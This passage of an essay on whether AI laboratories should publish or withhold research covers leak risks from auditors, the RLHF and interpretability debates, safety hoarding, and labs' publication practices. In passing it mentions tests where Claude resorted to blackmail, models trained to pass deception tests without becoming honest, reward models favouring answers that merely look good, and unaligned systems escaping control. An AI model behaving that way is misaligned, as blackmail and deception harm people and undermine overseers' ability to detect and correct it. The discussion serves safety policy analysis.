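*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that leading companies publish information about trends and risks in the automation of their own research. This would require no treaty and would make a hidden lead harder to maintain, but it would also give competitors some information. METR's estimate, for example, suggests that a laboratory can nearly double its pace largely by using AI. Competitors who already use AI throughout their research probably learned little from that estimate. They would have learned much more from an exact account of which tasks Anthropic had automated and how.

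Confidential disclosure is harder to assess, because every new reader could leak the research. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking it in a given month. If 500 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak that month is 63 percent. Adding ten auditors raises the chance only to 64 percent, while adding 500 outside safety researchers instead raises it to 86 percent. Auditors add more risk when few people know the method. If only five employees know it, ten auditors raise the monthly chance from 1 percent to 3 percent.

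The calculation assumes that auditors are as discreet as employees. They may be more careful, since an auditor known for leaking would get no more work. But an auditor who visits several laboratories can unintentionally carry ideas between them, and a laboratory can hire an auditor away. A state that learns a valuable method through its inspectors may pass it to its military or to a favoured company, and under an agreement with mutual inspections, each state would learn the other's methods.

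For months during METR's first assessment, only a small group within the organisation could see and discuss all the information. In one exercise, a single employee worked on a company's systems for three weeks and couldn't tell his manager how it was going. Such precautions probably reduce leaks, but they also made the assessment worse. When METR's researchers could talk to a wider range of colleagues, considerations came up that the small group had missed. An auditor who can't consult anyone loses some of the benefit Konwinski sees in having many people look for mistakes.

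Safety researchers are harder to include than auditors because there are more of them and most need to publish. Some people in the field have suggested that a group of laboratories share private work with independent researchers who agree to confidentiality and limits on publication. Doctoral students and academics would gain little from research they couldn't publish under their own names. The arrangement might suit independent researchers better, but there are few of them, and each would add some risk of a leak. A laboratory could reduce that risk by letting them experiment on the new model while keeping the training method secret.

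The company also usually decides what its auditors may tell everyone else. This seems to have worked in the first assessment, where METR could state that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies hadn't removed information important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to warn readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that readers would have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

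The difference probably reflects what METR was investigating. A company can explain how it keeps its agents under control without helping competitors much, but explaining why its research has become faster would give away some of the method. Selective disclosure therefore works least well for showing how fast a private lead is growing, which outsiders have few other ways to find out. A law could give regulators the full evidence and prevent companies from removing any of it, but the public would still have to trust the regulators.

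## Research that serves both alignment and capabilities

A laboratory that wants to withhold its capabilities research has to decide which results count, and some of those results are also alignment research. Suppose a language model can write good code but often writes bad code, because it imitates the average programmer in its training data. Developing a method that gets the model to write the best code it can is alignment research because it brings the model's behaviour closer to what its developers intend, and capabilities research because it lets them sell a better product.

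Laboratories can publish dangerous methods as safety work if the rule for withholding is too narrow, but a rule that is too broad keeps alignment researchers, who Soares thinks already have too little time, from reading each other's results. MIRI avoided classifying each result by keeping its research private by default, but if the whole field did the same, researchers would find it hard to build on each other's work.

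### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

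*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A 73 percent of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek could use a simple rule to reward R1 for correct mathematics, but no simple rule can identify a helpful or polite answer.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to better alignment methods. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and competitors hurried to respond. Christiano defended the work two months later in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. For example, RLHF rewards answers that look good to people, including some that are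 bad, and researchers can study this problem more realistically in models that have it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same techniques.

Christiano thought RLHF had done little for capabilities. He believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

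A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that at least half of that effect came from RLHF. He put total AI investment at perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano replied that releasing ChatGPT might have brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected an unusually large share of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI.

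They disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and said comparisons showed only a modest difference. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, and said he thought its aggressive behaviour in early 2023 made it commercially unviable. His example depended on Microsoft not having used RLHF, which was a guess, and another reader thought the company had simply trained the chatbot badly.

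A second critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF couldn't have been beneficial, because it made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that developing something sooner or differently still matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without him, alignment researchers gained a year of experience with it and developers gained a year of commercial use. Both effects are smaller if RLHF was inevitable, but that doesn't show which is larger.

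Most of this argument concerns doing the research and releasing a product, and keeping the method secret would not have prevented either. OpenAI could have kept every paper on RLHF private and still released ChatGPT. Competitors would then have had to work out RLHF themselves or use a substitute, which would have delayed them only a little if Christiano is right about the substitutes.

### Interpretability and new model designs

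Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day let researchers check whether a model is planning to deceive them. But someone who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one. In 2023 Soares wrote that he supports interpretability research but wants researchers to keep it private when it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He suggested they share such findings through a network of people at different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

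Soares didn't think the field was close to such findings yet, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would already have produced serious capabilities improvements, so researchers would need to start working in private before then. He considered it much more important to stop people from publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

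Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, discussed the same question that year and concluded that no general rule would work. They described three ways interpretability could help capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly, it might give somebody an idea for a new design, or interpretability tools might help engineers diagnose a model's faults faster. They knew of no finding that had directly improved a model, but two recent papers on model design had cited interpretability research as an inspiration.

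The papers tried to replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares each word with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. State space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead, need only slightly more than twice as much, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to investigate why. One came from Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the other, a model had to remember pairs of symbols and recall the second when shown the first.

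Older state space models did badly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular symbol and to compare symbols across the text, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both. The table's last column gives each design's perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

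| Design | Induction test (% correct) | Recall test (% correct) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |

Interpretability research clearly influenced this design, although Fu and colleagues also credit linear attention, an earlier form of attention that needs less compute. The practical value of that influence is less certain. Their best H3 model kept two ordinary attention layers and reached a perplexity of 19.6. When they added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, an older design that wasn't built around the tests, it reached 19.8. With attention layers in both models, H3's advantage shrank from three points to 0.2.

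*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and extended the tests, which it describes as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". In models with 335 million parameters, the new design matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent fewer training operations. The researchers tested no language models with a billion parameters or more. If the saving held at larger sizes, it would equal about two and a half months of the field's progress at the threefold yearly rate.

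*Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Chan replied in a comment that, as far as he knew, none of the improvements people had credited to interpretability were used in the best models of the time. He thought most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose out to simpler designs with more computation. But he added that because so few ideas last, one that did could have a very large effect, and the record so far is weak evidence about that risk.

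The record also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay defending the field, counts informal studies of attention, such as work on "attention sinks" (words that attract far more attention than their meaning justifies), and credits them with "numerous fundamental improvements". Capabilities researchers would do much of this work anyway to improve their models, so it is better evidence that understanding models is useful than that publishing alignment research is dangerous.

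### Three tests for a mixed result

A laboratory could classify a result by its purpose, by its likely users, or by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. Purpose is the easiest to judge, and by that test both RLHF and most interpretability work count as alignment research. But a competitor can use a published result for a different purpose. Companies could also describe their work in whatever way the rules favoured. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, raises the possibility that a law requiring companies to publish safety research would lead them to label it as capabilities research. A rule against publishing capabilities research would give them a reason to label that work as safety research. Christiano doesn't think improving RLHF is automatically alignment research, and wants a reason to believe that the work addresses important failures.

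The likely users of a finding are a better guide to whether to publish it. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most people in machine learning don't work on alignment, so a popular conference paper will mainly reach people who want more capable models. They suggested showing risky findings to a few trusted colleagues first and publishing the rest widely. But an alignment method protects nobody if only alignment researchers use it. The developers who might build unaligned AGI need it most, and they are also the most able to exploit any capabilities gain.

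The remaining test is whether publishing a result would speed up alignment research more than it would speed up AGI. Suppose it would bring AGI forward by one month and the completion of alignment research forward by three. In the rough model used earlier, where alignment research is equally likely to finish at any time within ten years before or after AGI, this net gain of two months lowers the chance that AGI comes first by 2/240, or about 0.8 percentage points. If the numbers were reversed, publication would raise that chance by the same amount.

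This is the comparison that matters for the risk of unaligned AGI, but people with different views of alignment will estimate the numbers differently. Christiano accepts that most of the benefits he claims wouldn't exist if methods like RLHF could never work on advanced systems. Someone who believes they could never work would count the three months as close to zero.

Commenters on the H3 post disagreed about whether such research usually helps capabilities or alignment more. One argued that interpretability findings will mostly help capabilities, because improving a model is easier than aligning it and more people are trying. He recommended studying narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values, whose answers would have little use outside alignment. Another replied that if there are many easy ways to improve a model, one more adds little, while a single workable approach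 to a hard problem like alignment could be worth a great deal. Both arguments are plausible, so the difficulty of alignment doesn't determine which effect is larger, and a laboratory has to consider each finding individually.

If rivals would soon discover the capabilities findings anyway, even a modest benefit to alignment would justify publication. Some researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted would consider whether to publish before starting the work, because they thought that research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing at all.

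### Attackers and defenders

Computer security researchers have long debated a similar problem, because announcing a flaw in a program helps both the criminals who could exploit it and the engineers who could fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps those trying to stop them.

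Their framework begins with what attackers gain. Publication makes little difference if an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where an attacker is skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps strong groups that had missed it, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help those that can't afford the training.

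Shevlane and Dafoe say a researcher should ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask which decision the whole field should make. As a principle for setting a common policy, this answers the objection that someone else will publish anyway. But a laboratory that knows others won't follow the policy can still correctly conclude that withholding its own work will achieve little.

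Under the framework, how much publication helps defenders depends on whether it tells them something new, whether more people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Disclosing software flaws helps defenders by these criteria, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. AI misuse can be much harder to fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Nuclear weapons are harder still, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, but they leave out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether publication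 is good overall.

### When the harm is an accident

Unaligned AGI would usually be an accident, and Shevlane and Dafoe discuss accidents only in an appendix. In an accident, the danger comes from careless developers rather than attackers, and the main defence is to fix the technology itself. A researcher can delay publishing a method until a fix is ready, or publish it so that others can look for one.

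The risk that others build unaligned AGI makes pure capabilities results more dangerous to publish, because more people could cause harm with them, but it strengthens the case for publishing safety methods. Only a few groups want to use AI for an attack, but any developer with enough chips could build an unaligned system by mistake. If that system escaped control, there might be no time to fix it, whereas a software flaw can be fixed afterwards.

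A safety method is safer to publish when the people who might cause the harm also want to avoid it. A terrorist won't install a safeguard against his own attack, but a careless AI developer doesn't want to cause harm and might adopt a cheap way to keep its AI under control. The method only has to reach the few developers capable of building AGI. It may still not help if it is expensive or slows the model down, or if the developer doesn't believe in the danger.

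When a result advances both capabilities and safety, its effect on risk depends largely on whether readers adopt the safety part. In an invented example, only one developer can build AGI, and it has a 20 percent chance of building it unaligned. A paper then describes a cheaper training method, which lets a second developer with the same 20 percent chance build AGI, and a control method that halves the risk for anyone who uses it. The chance that at least one developer builds unaligned AGI is 19 percent if both use the control method, 28 percent if only one does, and 36 percent if neither does. Publishing the control method alone would lower the risk to 10 percent if the first developer used it, so separating the two parts is worth considerable effort.

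Some safety methods are risky to publish even if they don't advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers would train their models to pass any published test for deception. A model might then learn to pass the test without becoming honest, and researchers would lose a way of detecting its deception. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that a system for detecting AI-written news could help a forger pick the articles most likely to go undetected. It may therefore be worth keeping a test from the people who train the model, even if the method behind it is public.

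### Safety methods that companies keep to themselves

Companies might also keep safety methods private for commercial reasons, which would leave their rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or want a head start when regulation becomes stricter. If a method is too expensive to use, publishing it would invite criticism of the company for not using it. Publishing research that reveals a problem without a solution can also make the company look bad.

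There is good evidence that companies leave some safety research unpublished, but much less about why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published, though the work he described mostly concerned practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks was published. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. These accounts can all be true if some teams have more freedom to publish than others.

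Former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had become reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models, according to a *Financial Times* report that the post summarises. Two Anthropic researchers told the post's writer that their company generally lets staff publish safety work, though not all of it is published. At any company, much research may stay private because writing a good paper takes time, and a small improvement to a known method may not seem worth the effort.

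None of these accounts includes an example of a company withholding a particular safety method that a rival needed. The material Anthropic removed from METR's report in November 2026 was evidence about the pace of its research, not a safety method. The clearest evidence that companies have a motive to withhold safety knowledge comes from driverless cars. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry said their companies treated knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But buyers of driverless cars care a great deal about crashes, so a safer car sells better.

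A commenter doubted that the same incentive applies to the worst dangers from AI. If an AI company's model caused human extinction, its customers would suffer no more than everyone else, so they have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes extinction slightly less likely. By this reasoning, companies are most likely to keep private the methods that make products more reliable in everyday use. Some of those methods, such as a way to stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks, could also matter for AGI.

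Publishing safety findings can also hurt the company that publishes them. Another commenter recalled that when Anthropic reported tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles attacked Claude, although few other companies were publishing such tests. If a company avoids a test because it fears such coverage, it learns nothing, which is worse than running the test and keeping the result private.

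The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets companies share safety information without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description doesn't mention sharing methods for dealing with them or specify how binding the agreement is. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that policymakers separate knowledge essential to safety, which carmakers should share, from design details they may keep. AI companies would find this separation harder. One commenter's example is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise work they can't easily check themselves. It is a large part of safety research at leading laboratories, and the same techniques give developers better feedback for training more capable models.

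## What laboratories publish, and why

The leading American laboratories publish less about how they build their models than they did in 2020. Some give safety as one reason, but secrecy also protects their profits. Keeping a training method private delays other developers by the same amount whatever the motive, but the motive helps predict what a company will do when caution would cost it money.

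### OpenAI

OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it adopted its charter in April 2018, but it already expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less, and OpenAI was still a nonprofit with little to sell.

OpenAI's first well-known attempt to hold something back came in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam. The fear was misuse, not unaligned AGI. OpenAI withheld the weights but described the method, and in August two computer scientists announced that they had built their own copy. OpenAI released larger versions over the year, and the full one in November.

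When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. It left the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the training data and the training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. The report still included exam scores and a long account of safety tests. In its charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. But Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that March that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change.

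### Anthropic

Anthropic's stated policy is closer to what Soares and Bensinger asked for. Its *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, sorts the company's research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models generally better, including through more efficient training and better reinforcement learning. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work.

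What Anthropic publishes depends largely on where it draws the line between alignment and capabilities research. It counts both RLHF and Constitutional AI as alignment work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. This lets a developer train a well-behaved chatbot with far fewer human judgements, so competitors could use it to make a better product more cheaply. Anthropic accepts that such methods are often economically valuable and argues that later alignment research builds on them.

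The company has since kept publishing a lot of alignment and interpretability research, along with long reports on the safety tests of its major models. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that Anthropic says it is committed to publishing all its safety research. Its own researchers made a weaker claim, that staff could generally publish safety work but some of it stayed private. Anthropic's removal of material from METR's report in November 2026 was consistent with the 2023 policy, since the material concerned what had made its research faster.

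### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind used to publish more freely than either of them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers now needed more approvals, and those on generative AI that managers considered strategic could wait six months. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

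DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing, that it had updated its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, and that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. It did continue to publish work connected with its commercial models. Google DeepMind's *Publications*, a selection on its website, includes a March 2025 paper on using Gemini to turn text into numerical representations for search and similar tasks. But the scientists had complained about which papers the company held back, and publishing many others doesn't address that complaint.

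A six-month embargo can provide much of the delay that permanent secrecy would. In the earlier example, where a leak took 12 months on average and rediscovery took nine, publishing at once sped the follower up by about four months. If the leader publishes after six months, the follower can use the paper in month seven, and by then there is a 74 percent chance that it already has the method. The average speed-up falls to about 1.3 months. If the rates in the example were right, an embargo set for commercial reasons could therefore provide about two thirds of the delay from permanent secrecy. A small developer that would never have found the method is delayed by only the six months of the embargo.

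### Developers that release weights

Several large developers still release weights, often with a paper on the method, but each has kept something back.

| Developer | Published | Kept back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Weights and detailed papers for V3 (2024) and R1 (2025) | Training data |
| Moonshot | Weights and a paper for Kimi K2 (2025) | Training data |
| Alibaba | Weights and a technical report for most Qwen3 models (2025) | Training data, and the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max |
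| Mistral | A paper on training its Magistral reasoning models, and weights for Mistral Large 3 (both 2025) | Training data, and the weights of Mistral Medium 3 |
| Meta | Weights and a long paper for Llama 3 (2024), weights for Llama 4 (2025) | Training data, and a technical report for Llama 4 |

Moonshot's paper shows why such disclosures can be valuable even to well-equipped followers. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described an efficient new optimiser, Muon, in a blog post. Moonshot found that Muon became unstable in very large models, developed a fix, and reported that the fix worked throughout the training of a trillion-parameter model, a test few developers can afford to run themselves.

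Meta's record is the most mixed. It explained in detail how it trained Llama 3, but released Llama 4 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out.

### Scores and counts

The best-known measure of openness is an index that academic researchers have compiled since 2023, which scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes in method may explain part of the fall. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. In 2024 every company prepared its own report for the index, often including new information, but in 2025 some didn't, so the researchers had to search for public information instead.

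| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't take part, but this can't explain the fall in Meta's. Of the six companies the researchers assessed in all three years, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

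The index is only a rough guide to openness about capabilities research, because it covers the whole business of making and selling a model. A company gains points for revealing where it got its training data and how it processed them, which would help a follower build AGI, but also for revealing its energy use or its policy on customers' data, which wouldn't. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although all three had given away models that other developers could build on. IBM, which sells AI to businesses and doesn't compete to build the most capable model, scored 95. A laboratory that followed Soares's advice perfectly would lose points for hiding its methods but could still score well on risks, safeguards and use.

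Counts of papers have a similar weakness. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026) describes a study of 317 private AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for papers on which a company's researcher was the first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received almost 40 percent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

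The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. It would have missed OpenAI's announcement of o1, for example. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a widely adopted one, so a company could publish more papers every year while keeping its few important methods private.

Separate counts of safety research would be more useful for judging motives, though not conclusive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The share of safety work would rise at a laboratory that withheld research only out of caution, as OpenAI's charter anticipated, but also at one that withheld its best methods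 for profit and found that safety papers helped its image.

### MIRI's rule of non-disclosure by default

Two organisations that feared unaligned AGI wrote publication rules with no obvious commercial purpose. MIRI announced the first in November 2018. Most research institutes publish good results unless there is a reason not to. MIRI reversed this default for most of its new research, keeping results private unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

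MIRI's procedure for deciding what to publish was meant to be light. According to one view from inside MIRI, researchers could release a research program without any bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public. If someone felt uneasy, keeping the work private by default gave them time to think, and they didn't have to justify the delay to anyone.

Soares gave reasons for the rule besides the danger of advancing AI capabilities. Researchers who expect to publish everything may avoid lines of thought that could lead somewhere dangerous, and he wanted them to be able to think freely. Keeping work private would also save them the time of writing for outsiders. Much of MIRI's older theoretical work remained public.

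In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, which was the main work the rule kept private, had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 the institute had put public communication and policy ahead of research, and it now publishes long arguments for an international halt. The rule was therefore never seriously tested. If MIRI had found a powerful training method, keeping it secret might have delayed others, but MIRI seems to have had little that they would have wanted. Secrecy also meant that donors had to fund work they couldn't read, and that other researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

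### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment, published its own policy in July of that year for handling information that might speed up AGI. Two of the company's founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, came from EleutherAI, the group that had tried to replicate GPT-3 and give it away. The policy classified work as secret, private or public. Only named people could know about secret work, private work could circulate within a limited group, such as the company's staff, and anyone could see public work.

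Suppose an engineer at such a company discovers a cheaper training method while studying how a model works. She tells the people responsible for secrecy, who make the project secret and list the colleagues who need to know. Others in the office may know that the project exists but not what it has found. If other staff later need the method for alignment research, the company moves it to the private level. It publishes the method only if it decides that the benefit to alignment outweighs the help to capabilities.

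The main difference from MIRI's rule is that information is restricted within the organisation. At the leak rate assumed earlier for employees and auditors, a company that tells all 40 of its employees has a 62 percent chance of a leak within a year. If it tells only five, the chance is 11 percent, but the other 35 can't build on the method or notice its flaws.

Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account and copy the idea. In 2023 the company turned to designing AI systems whose reasoning people could follow, and Leahy became a prominent campaigner for limits on AI development. It is hard to say whether the policy delayed anyone, because a successfully kept secret would leave no public trace.

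A commercial laboratory can use the same technique. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared areas only after checking that their colleagues were also on the project. The report linked OpenAI's tighter security to fear that competitors would copy its work. An outsider who saw only the rules would have trouble telling OpenAI's motive from Conjecture's.

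### Telling caution from profit

The two motives are easier to distinguish in decisions where they recommend different things.

| Decision | A company protecting its profits | A company trying to prevent unaligned AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a new training method | Usually not | No |
| Announce a record test score | Yes, to attract customers and investors | Seldom, because it is an existence proof |
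| Release its most capable model | As soon as it is ready to sell | Later, or once rivals have something similar |
| Publish a cheap way to make models safer | Not if safety gives it an advantage | Yes, unless it also improves capabilities |
| Report a serious flaw in its own model | Reluctantly | Promptly |

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model is the clearest case of a company choosing caution at some commercial cost. Anthropic had trained the model by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because the company was wary of demonstrating new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention.

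Anthropic began deploying Claude when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had become "smaller", which implies that a gap remained. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum thread about the statement, a reader objected that Claude still sounded more advanced than what the public had. The reader feared that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that most professed to care about safety, were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. Keeping training methods private does nothing to prevent this, because a released model shows competitors what is possible, and they can distill it by training their own models on its outputs.

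Anthropic argues that some safety research needs the most capable models, so a careful laboratory can't stay far behind the frontier. Someone who accepts this can also defend selling those models to pay for the research. A cautious company with that belief would release products much as a commercial one does, which makes the test less decisive. The cautious company should still be more willing than its rivals to delay a release and to say little about how far ahead it is.

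OpenAI's announcements of GPT-4 and o1 fit the commercial motive better than caution. In both cases OpenAI hid the method and advertised the result, which helps sell a product but also shows competitors what to aim for. Caution doesn't easily explain doing both, unless OpenAI thought that warning the public justified helping competitors.

Companies' treatment of safety findings also fits the safety rationale poorly. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google delayed publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as the one Google eventually released, and that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. This reason has some force if the danger comes mainly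 from the most capable systems, but a weaker model can still have new faults, and reporting them would reveal little about how it was trained.

DeepMind's restrictions covered findings that contain no training method. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, besides the unflattering papers on Gemini mentioned earlier, scientists said the company had held back research showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked some work on other systems' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. A short delay of that kind is good security practice, but hiding an unfavourable comparison with a rival's model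 protects only the company.

In October 2026 there was further evidence that commercial reasons influence what outsiders learn about safety. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A company worried about unaligned AGI might also want to stop an evaluator from publishing the company's training methods, but that worry would justify control only over passages that describe methods, not over the evaluator's conclusions.

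On this evidence, the three companies withhold methods for both safety and profit, and profit is the main reason at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's stated policy fits the safety rationale better, but its product releases and dealings with evaluators look much more like its rivals'. Commercial secrecy still delays followers, so people who want capabilities research withheld may welcome it. But they can't rely on it, because a company that hides a method to protect its profits will publish when publishing is more profitable.

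### Why laboratories publish all the same

Publishing can help a laboratory attract researchers. A DeepMind scientist told the *Financial Times* that not being allowed to publish was "a career killer". *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks research and engineering staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules.

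The same figures suggest that the rules weren't the main cause. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, and Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would probably not have chosen a company that generally keeps them private. Staff also mentioned higher pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. A laboratory that offers enough in pay, morale and shares can probably recruit well without publishing its best methods, though it may lose the people who care most about open science.

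Publication also builds a reputation with customers, investors and other scientists, partly because outsiders can check the claims. Ioannidis, who in 2015 drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from the blood-testing company Theranos, argues that without such research nobody can tell whether a company's results are real. DeepSeek put R1 through peer review at *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025, and the reviewers' questions led the company to disclose more about its training. Scientific norms worked as intended here, but they can also draw out details that a competitor trying to catch up would want.

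Companies sometimes publish to set a standard. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data, and competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted it. A protocol benefits its inventor more when others use it, because every tool that supports it also works with the inventor's models. The Model Context Protocol probably made all the companies' systems more useful, so by a strict definition Anthropic had published capabilities research, though it did not reveal how to train a better model.

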